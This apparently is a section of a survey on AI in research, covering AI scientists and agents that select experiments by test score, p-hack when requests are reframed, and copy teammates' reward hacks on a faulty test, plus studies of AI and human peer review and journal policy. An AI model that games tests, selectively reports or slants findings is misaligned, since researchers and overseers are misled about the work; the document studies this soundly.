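Selective reporting was the most serious problem. A researcher who runs many experiments and reports the one with the best test score is partly reporting luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and asked which was best. They then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49 per cent of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

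This is partly the designers' fault, because they let the part of the system that chooses between experiments see the test scores, which they could have hidden. The underlying models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the study shows how little a reader would notice. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected such problems with 51 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. When it also had the code and a log of the work, its accuracy was 74 per cent.

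### AI analysts and significant results

In much of social science and medicine, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who runs twenty independent tests where no effect exists has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result and reporting only that one is called p-hacking. An AI agent can run hundreds of analyses cheaply, which *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) identifies as a new risk for empirical science.

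Agents often refuse to p-hack when asked openly. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Asher and colleagues, who gave two coding agents data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents kept their estimates stable even when the user explicitly asked for significant results, but they complied when the user described the same search as a way of bounding the uncertainty. The agents seem to have learned to refuse explicit requests for p-hacking, but not to recognize the practice when it is described as a legitimate method.

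*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a similar weakness. The researchers told agents to choose the defensible analysis that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs with this instruction, compared with 2 of 20 without it. It did this mainly by changing how it reached a verdict, and it quoted a rule fixed in advance in 2 runs instead of 10. OpenAI's Codex responded differently, and its changes in method were unrelated to Claude Code's.

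In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), Claude refused outright to pick the most compelling finding. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that Claude generally resists such selection. They also found that agents made some choices because those choices seemed sensible to them, whether or not the result was significant.

These were all laboratory tests whose output somebody was going to read, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Evidence from ordinary work is rarer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) comes from a company whose staff used an AI agent to analyse experiments comparing two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable results. Some users had asked it to suggest valid reasons for excluding a particular date. The company now audits finished sessions for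 such requests.

Pressure can also change a report without changing any number in it. *Reporting Under Pressure* put models under pressure, for example by telling them that a significant finding would matter for the user's career. The tone of the models' reports shifted far more than the facts did. A reader who looks only at the summary could still be misled.

Human researchers do this too. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the case of Wansink, who resigned after investigators found that his group had repeatedly reanalysed data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of the group's papers. One case doesn't show how common the practice is, and surveys such as Brooker's rely on self-reports. The experiments on AI systems record what the systems did, often after experimenters deliberately pushed them, so comparing the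 two kinds of figures can't show which group is more honest. Effort is a clearer difference, because a human analyst has to spend hours on every extra attempt, which used to limit how far anyone could search.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Research agents increasingly work in teams and build on one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one of them reward hacks, meaning that it satisfies the measure used to score it without doing the task the measure stands for. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered every experiment, publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data.

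Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

Among agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of those working alone cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among lone agents given that sentence and fell to 4 of 68 among agents in teams whose instructions omitted it.

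From the second round, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

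Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. They may take the word "accepted" as permission, since fewer agents copied a cheat after a note said that an audit had reversed its acceptance (68 per cent, down from 96). They may also learn a method from the record, because the cheat was the only code anyone had seen pass. The second explanation accounts better for agents that copied rejected cheats.

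Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Nothing in these networks was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. Warnings worked much less well when a cheat was marked as accepted in the record. In a separate team experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no such label.

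The habit of cheating was not very durable. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record). But the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. The models had not changed, so the cheating spread through the text the agents were reading.

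An equivalent in mathematics would be a swarm of agents copying one teammate's exploit for a bug in Lean's kernel. Vaid's experiments don't show how likely that is, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude's perfect record may not carry over to other settings. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

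## Do AI reviewers judge papers more reliably than human reviewers?

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught almost every cheat, but it only had to check short programs. A research paper can go wrong in many more ways, and its reviewers also have to decide whether it deserves publication. Human reviewers are not very consistent in these decisions, and they miss many flaws.

### Two committees, the same papers

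NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

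Submissions then grew more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that decisions had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the reviewers. Of 882 duplicated papers, 203 (23 per cent) got an acceptance from one committee and a rejection from the other. On average the committees accepted 22.7 per cent of these papers. If they had picked that share at random, they would have disagreed on

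2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent

of the papers. Real reviewing therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement that coin-tossing would have produced. In terms of Cohen's kappa, the measure that Geist and colleagues used, this is about 0.35, and the 2014 figures give about 0.33. The conference had not become noticeably more arbitrary, but it had been fairly arbitrary to begin with.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

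Afterwards, the chairs who had handled the disputed papers could read the other committee's reviews. In 48 per cent of their answers they called the paper borderline. In 45 per cent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 per cent they conceded that the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered a flaw in each to be fatal.

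Much of the disagreement, however, came from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, that reviewer's general generosity, and that reviewer's personal view of the paper. After they removed generosity, the shared and personal views contributed almost equally to the variation in scores.

As with referees in mathematics, better agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that always agree because both count a paper's references. Some inconsistency can help, because if every reviewer makes the same mistake, the same kind of paper gets rejected everywhere. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. An author with a good but unfashionable paper can therefore try again elsewhere, but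 this would be pointless if every conference used the same reviewer.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere tended to collect more citations if they had scored higher. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. Accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and citations measure influence more than correctness.

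### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers can measure accuracy more directly by putting known errors into a paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers were trained in person or with a self-taught package, but the training made little difference.

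The reviewers may have noticed more than they wrote down. In an earlier experiment at the same journal, editors planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer reported more than five. One of those reviewers later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper had seemed beyond saving, so they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. Such a review gives the editors good advice but is scored as finding only three of the eight errors.

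This can't be the whole explanation for the low scores. Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the rest, but they would have reported fewer if they had stopped counting once they decided to reject the paper. Over 60 per cent of them reported the most commonly noticed error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the other reviewers. Many reviewers who would have let the paper through therefore missed this basic fault, or at least didn't mention it.

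### AI systems as error-finders

A checker's recall is the share of actual errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. A checker could get perfect recall by objecting to every line, but its precision would be very low.

In May 2025 AI systems did badly at finding known errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a set of 83 published papers and preprints with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of these errors, and only 6.1 per cent of the errors it reported matched a known one. In four attempts it found 63 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated figures.

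The precision figure may be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every report that didn't match a listed error as a false alarm. But they judged from case studies that the models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list.

Later work suggests that unlisted errors are common, at least in AI research. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker that looks for errors in one pass and tries to remove false alarms in a second. It ignores matters of opinion, such as whether a result is new or important. They ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR or at the journal TMLR. The checker reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper, and at least one error in all but 19 papers.

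Members of the team reviewed 316 of these reports by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 per cent. To estimate recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had helped to write, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. If both rates held for the whole collection, about 3.9 of the 4.7 errors reported per paper would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 errors.

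Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a slip in a formula that affects nothing else. But the checker also flagged potentially substantive errors, such as an invalid proof, in 24 per cent of the ICLR papers, 31 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 36 per cent of the TMLR papers. The average number of errors per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

Some of the rise in recall from 21 to 60 per cent in seven months is probably progress, but SPOT was also a harder test. The authors, and often reviewers too, had already missed its errors, whereas Bianchi's team invented theirs and made some of them easy to spot. The precision figures are not comparable either. Bianchi's team judged each reported error on its merits instead of comparing it with a list, and seeing what the checker had already pointed out may have made them more inclined to agree.

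The comparison between the checker's 60 per cent and the roughly 30 per cent that the *BMJ*'s reviewers managed is even weaker, because the papers, fields and errors were all different. Bianchi and colleagues did not give their altered papers to human reviewers, but their results do show that AI can find many real errors in papers that human reviewers have approved.

For a similar survey of mathematics, *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated system on more than 37,000 arXiv papers and reported error rates of 9.6 per cent in numerical analysis and 6.5 per cent in geometric topology. The system found no errors in 93 papers on category theory, a very abstract branch of algebra. Rivin suggests that such papers are easier for automated analysis, but they might also contain errors that the system can't detect. The number of reported errors isn't enough to determine which explanation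 is right.

### The MathArena audit

The same ambiguity affects the most recent survey. In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics, published an audit in which GPT-6.1 Sol checked arXiv papers. The model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and rated for severity. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by audit co-author Tim Gehrunger, gives the following results.

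| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The intention is clear, but the statement is not literally true | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, so that a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row suggests that major errors became four times rarer, but 1.5 per cent of 137 papers is only two papers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 0.2 to 5.2 per cent, so the true fall could be very large or quite small.

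Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The audit found major errors in 41 papers, 39 of them in the earlier group. If those 41 had been scattered at random among all 793 papers, the chance of two or fewer landing in the later group would have been less than 2 per cent. The more common findings also changed. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from about 36 per cent in the earlier group to about 61 per cent in the later one. The model evidently raised fewer objections to the later papers, but these figures don't explain why.

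Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and corrected what it found. Many colleagues have told him they do this. In a different field, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) encouraged the practice in January 2026 by offering authors feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline. The tool commented on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour, which shows that authors will use such a service.

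If this explanation is right, mathematics papers have improved, though perhaps by less than the audit suggests. Suppose ten of 100 papers have a false main theorem, and a model can detect six of the ten. An audit with that model would give an error rate of 6 per cent. If all the authors then run the same model before posting and fix what it finds, the next audit will give a rate of zero, although four papers are still wrong. The audit no longer measures errors because authors have already removed the ones it can detect.

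Gehrunger's other explanation is that a model may be worse at detecting errors in an argument that AI generated. More than a quarter of the arXiv papers from August and September acknowledged some use of AI. If this explanation is right, the later papers could contain as many errors as the earlier ones.

Researchers could test the explanations by having human specialists, another company's model or formalization in Lean check recent papers in which GPT-6.1 Sol found no errors. If these checks rarely found errors, that would support the view that the papers had improved.

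None of these figures covers every kind of error, because a search for counterexamples can only expose false theorems. The audit would have missed the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem, for example, since the theorem is true.

### AI feedback on human reviews

Conferences have also tried using AI to improve what human reviewers write. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 of a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, it sent private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to results in the paper for one version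 of Llama, and the reviewer asked about a newer version and a particular dataset instead.

Reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4 per cent of the reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. The comparison used only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions, so it was not a random sample of all the reviews.

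The suggestions made little difference to decisions. The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thakkar and colleagues had not tried to change decisions, and they designed the system not to add new criticisms. It also seldom pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings of a paper, because they allowed this only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can make reviews more specific, but it didn't test whether the reviewers' verdicts became more accurate.

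### Official and unofficial AI reviews

Many reviewers began using AI before there was an official system for it. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6 per cent of ICLR reviewers used language models in 2024. Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. It estimated that AI had written about 21 per cent of them entirely and that more than half showed signs of AI use. The two estimates don't give an exact growth rate, because the first is a share of reviewers and the second is a share of reviews, and because detection software makes mistakes.

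AAAI-26, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was the first large conference to openly commission AI reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that their system wrote a clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its overall story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier work. It then criticized and revised its own draft. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

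In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated both AI and human reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasized minor issues. Among the reviewers and chairs, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

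There are reasons to discount these ratings somewhat. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from AI. A review can also seem thorough and still be wrong. Authors may have favored the AI reviews because these gave no score and so could not hurt their paper's chances. Consistent with this, the preference for AI was stronger among authors than among reviewers and chairs.

Biswas and colleagues therefore tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It caught 64 per cent of them, while the same model with a single simple instruction caught 43 per cent. The system caught 76 per cent of errors of correctness and 45 per cent of errors in how a paper presented its significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53 per cent of that last group, but some of its findings did not make it into the final review. The test is weakened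 by its use of one language model to plant the errors and another to decide whether the review had caught them. It also measured only recall, so it can't show how many false objections the system raised.

Survey respondents also found the AI reviews weak on significance. The most frequent complaint in their written comments was that the reviews judged novelty, importance and impact poorly. A journal that used such a system for the quick opinions Greiffenhagen described would be relying on it for the task people thought it did worst.

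NeurIPS designed a randomized experiment for 2026 that avoids one problem with the AAAI survey. Participating reviewers work without help on some papers, with a language model on others, and with a language model and structured guidance on the rest. The chairs who rate the finished reviews don't know what help, if any, the reviewer had. The experiment will compare human reviewers with and without AI, but it still measures chairs' opinions of the reviews rather than the number of errors caught.

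### Style and manipulation

A reviewer that is influenced by a paper's style as well as its findings gives an advantage to authors who know the preferred style. At the large machine-learning conferences, reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weak papers. This made them seem to favour papers written with AI help, which were over-represented among the weak ones, but the apparent favouritism disappeared once researchers controlled for quality. The leniency is still a fault, and reviews written entirely by AI also give scores so close together that they hardly separate good papers from bad.

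Authors can also tailor their writing to an AI reviewer. The manuscript is the system's input, so wording that a human reader would ignore or never notice may influence the verdict. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would start to write for an AI reviewer's preferences at the expense of the science.

An author can tailor a paper to an AI reviewer without any special trick, by running a public model on a draft, changing what it flags, and repeating until it flags nothing more. Some of those changes will correct real mistakes, but others may only make a weak step sound more convincing, which was the danger when DeepSeek's team trained a model to satisfy an automatic proof checker. Tailoring a paper to a human referee is harder because the author doesn't know who the referee will be and gets only two or three rounds of comments.

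### Checkers that miss the same errors

An editor who distrusts one AI review can order a second almost for free. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems miss different errors. Suppose each misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, both will miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4 per cent, of the errors. If they always fail on the same errors, the pair still misses 20 per cent, and the second review has added nothing except false confidence.

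Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share q of the errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses (0 when they are independent, 1 when they are identical), then the share that both miss is

q² + φ·q·(1 − q).

With q = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, this comes to 12 per cent, three times the figure for independent checkers.

In the SPOT results, a single run of o3 found 18.4 per cent of the errors, and four runs together found 37.8 per cent. If every error had been equally hard to find and the runs had been independent, four runs would have found about 56 per cent (1 − 0.816⁴). Repeating the check helped, but some errors were much harder for the model than others, and it tended to miss those every time.

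Different reviewers built from similar models may have the same problem. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers, using a score that is higher when two reviews are more alike. Human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. The gap was wider for reviews of *different* papers, which scored 0.470 when written by humans and 0.646 when written by GPT-5.1. This was partly because the AI reviewers kept asking questions that would fit almost any paper, such as how sensitive the method is.

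The similarity between the reviews is only indirect evidence of shared blind spots. Two excellent reviewers would also write similar reports about the same paper, because they would find the same faults. But excellence can't explain why reviews of different papers were so alike. A better test would be to plant errors in papers, give the papers to several AI systems and several people, and record which errors each one missed.

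A few individual cases already exist. For example, a panel of AI checkers passed two badly flawed Olympiad proofs, and lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel.

A human reviewer can therefore be worth keeping even if AI systems find more errors. If an AI checker catches 60 per cent of errors, as Bianchi's did, and a person catches 30 per cent, roughly as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, together they miss 28 per cent (0.4 × 0.7), provided their misses are independent. Two AI checkers that each catch 60 per cent would miss fewer only if the correlation between their misses were below 0.5. The rates come from different fields, so the example is only illustrative, but it fits the AAAI survey, in which many reviewers thought that people and AI had each caught things the other missed.

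This advantage disappears if the human reviewer has a model do the review. ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If the 21 per cent of reviews that Pangram Labs classed as fully AI-written were spread at random, about a fifth of the papers would have received at least two of them. An editor who saw four names would assume that four people had read the paper, and could not know that two of the reports might have come from the same model.

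## How are research communities changing their rules?

AI has made papers quick to write, but an expert still needs hours or days to check one. In *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026), a mathematician at the University of Birmingham estimates that one person could now produce two papers a day on minor but useful questions, and still read them carefully enough that only subtle errors would be left for a referee to find.

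Suppose that 80 of every 100 papers submitted to a journal are sound, and that referees accept all of these and catch 70 per cent of the faulty ones. The journal then accepts 86 papers, of which 6, or about 7 per cent, are faulty. Now suppose that only 60 are sound, and that overworked referees catch only 40 per cent of the faulty ones. The journal then accepts 84 papers, of which 24, or about 29 per cent, are faulty. Worse submissions alone would raise the share of faulty papers to 17 per cent, and overworked referees alone would raise it to 13 per cent.

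The real proportions are unknown, but the number of papers is certainly growing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the monthly count roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. In mathematics, Craven counts 4,040 papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56 per cent.

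Conferences have handled the growth in submissions by recruiting more reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, which commissioned AI reviews, received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. A mathematics journal can't do this if only five people in the world can referee a paper. Craven also expects AI to shrink the pool of referees. Editors often look for people who have published in the area, but publications no longer show that someone is an expert if AI could have generated them. And mathematicians referee papers partly because others referee theirs, whereas an AI company that submits papers may do no refereeing in return.

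### Disclosure of AI use

The arXiv requires authors to report any significant use of generative AI. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked for statements about AI use in all 152 papers that appeared in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, during one week in September 2026. Of these, 85 (56 per cent) had no statement, 53 (35 per cent) reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for things like language or figures, and 6 stated that the authors had not used it.

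Nobody can tell how many of the 85 broke the rule, because authors who used no AI don't have to say so. De Bie therefore wants every paper to include a statement, and wrote to all of the roughly 300 authors to ask for one. De Bie had received 33 replies by mid-October. Several authors promised to add a statement, but some refused on principle to name the model they had used. The publisher Springer has told the editors of one journal that it will make statements compulsory by the end of the year.

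A good disclosure statement could help a referee decide where to look. For example, a referee who knows that a model wrote the proof of a lemma has a reason to read even its routine steps. De Bie recommends stating which models were used, which parts of the paper they worked on, and whether they explored ideas, proved results or checked them. The count measures how often authors disclose, not whether disclosure helps referees catch more errors.

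A vague disclosure rule may achieve very little. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes serving on the committee for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference required authors to disclose their use of AI, but those who ignored the rule rarely faced any penalty, and few of those who complied gave enough detail to be useful. SODA received about 50 per cent more papers than it expected. Of the 42 assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were poor papers that relied heavily on AI. Half of these were obvious, but the rest were harder to detect. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the later proofs, which had no substance. Another paper's authors admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether a generated paper could get past referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

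Kretschmer concludes that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosures, but doesn't claim that this would solve every problem. Such a requirement would not have stopped the authors who were experimenting on their referees, because they had good reason to conceal the experiment. A clear rule would at least let a committee reject such a paper as soon as the truth came out. The machine-learning conference ICLR already rejects papers without review if their authors used language models extensively and didn't disclose it.

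Authors who disclose that a model drafted their text may also have more trouble finding a reviewer than those who hide it. People who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that a reviewer of such a paper can't assume that the authors chose its claims deliberately and would defend them. They admit that AI prose is an imperfect sign of whether authors stand behind their claims, and would prefer conferences and journals to find a better one.

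### Limits on submissions

The arXiv has tightened its rules several times. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. In May it introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper containing "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, 404 Media reported.

A made-up reference is the clearest evidence of this kind. According to The Next Web, researchers found at least one made-up reference in about 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023, and in 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The arXiv's ban should discourage carelessness, but an author can escape it by checking only the references. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that the arXiv could enforce it at scale.

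On 1 October the arXiv also limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Its volunteer moderators don't referee papers, but they reject those that fall below its standards. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the arXiv improves its moderation tools.

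In October, the first month under the limit, the arXiv received 42,152 submissions, 4 per cent more than in September and another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, so this doesn't prove that the limit failed. But the limit can't curb growth that comes from many people each sending one or two papers. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. The delays that Dietterich complained of would be a better test than the total, because the limit could let moderators deal with ordinary authors' papers sooner even while submissions rise.

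### Penalties for reviewers who use AI

ICML, another machine-learning conference, set two policies for its 2026 reviewers, one banning language models and the other allowing limited help from them. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers declared which policy they wanted to follow. Authors could insist that their paper's reviewers use no AI, but only if they were willing to review without it themselves.

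Many ICML reviewers are also authors, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to punish an offending reviewer by rejecting every paper on which they are an author, regardless of its quality. In March 2026 the conference used this power to reject 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken rules they had explicitly accepted (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

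ICML probably missed most of the reviewers who broke its rules on language models. It punished 398, little more than 2 per cent of its reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that ICML also ran. Among respondents banned from using a language model, 22.5 per cent admitted using one anyway. Among those allowed limited help, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so these figures may not represent everyone.

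ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on AI use or a policy that allowed limited use. The policy made almost no difference to papers' scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer where limited use was allowed. Perhaps limited help doesn't change reviewers' opinions much, or perhaps the two groups behaved alike, because many reviewers ignored the ban and some of those allowed to use AI may have chosen not to. The experiment measured the effect of assigning a policy, which can be much smaller than the effect of following it.

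Under this penalty, ICML rejected 497 papers for reasons unrelated to their content, even though some of their co-authors had probably done nothing wrong. ICML accepted this drawback because the threat of rejection works only if reviewers have something to lose.

### Formalizing before review

The journal that received Fukui's paper on magic squares returned it without a full review. The reviewer who suggested Lean also advised him to publish the formal proof before submitting the paper anywhere. A journal could turn this one reviewer's advice into a rule.

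Such a rule would put the work of checking on the author. Fukui spent months on the formalization, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and no expert had to read the sixty pages. The formalization also lets anyone who wants to take up the problem start from the one claim Fukui had not proved, instead of from page one.

The rule would suit famous problems best, because experts can agree on the formal statement in advance. Ordinary papers have no such agreed statement. Fukui proposes a public register of agreed statements, to which any person or machine could submit a proof. A collection called Formal Conjectures already has many open problems written in Lean, including the magic-square problem.

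There is some evidence that a rule like this would catch errors. It exposed the gap in Fukui's paper, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October all lacked Lean code. But it would burden authors who have neither the training nor access to good AI systems, and those whose subjects Mathlib doesn't yet cover. It wouldn't reduce the number of papers for long, either. As models get better at writing Lean, more authors will be able to submit correct proofs of theorems that nobody needs, and editors will still have to find people to judge their importance.

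### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to agree on general principles. In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries, including historians, philosophers and computer scientists, met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. A working group of sixteen spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which they published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative have endorsed it, and 4,445 people have signed it.

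The working group names five values of mathematical research and a way AI threatens each. It makes recommendations to mathematicians, their organizations, governments and AI companies. The table lists one recommendation for each value.

| Value | Threat from AI | One recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true | Models produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs | Organizations should set standards for AI results, such as a human account of the main argument or a formal proof |
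| Named authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness | Models reuse published ideas without citing them | Authors should look for the sources of an AI-generated idea and admit it if they can't find them |
| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | People who lack access to AI systems, or refuse to use them, are at a disadvantage | Governments should fund public computing |
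| Experts judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without a paper | Organizations should insist on publication in refereed journals, proceedings or books |
| Mathematicians develop understanding and judgement, and choose their own research questions | People may choose questions because machines can answer them | Funders should support laboratories that are independent of industry |

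The working group's firmest demand is that responsibility for a paper's arguments and citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", however much of the paper a machine produced. Under this rule, authors cannot blame the model for an error or a missing reference. The demand also conflicts with OpenAI's view that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would be misleading.

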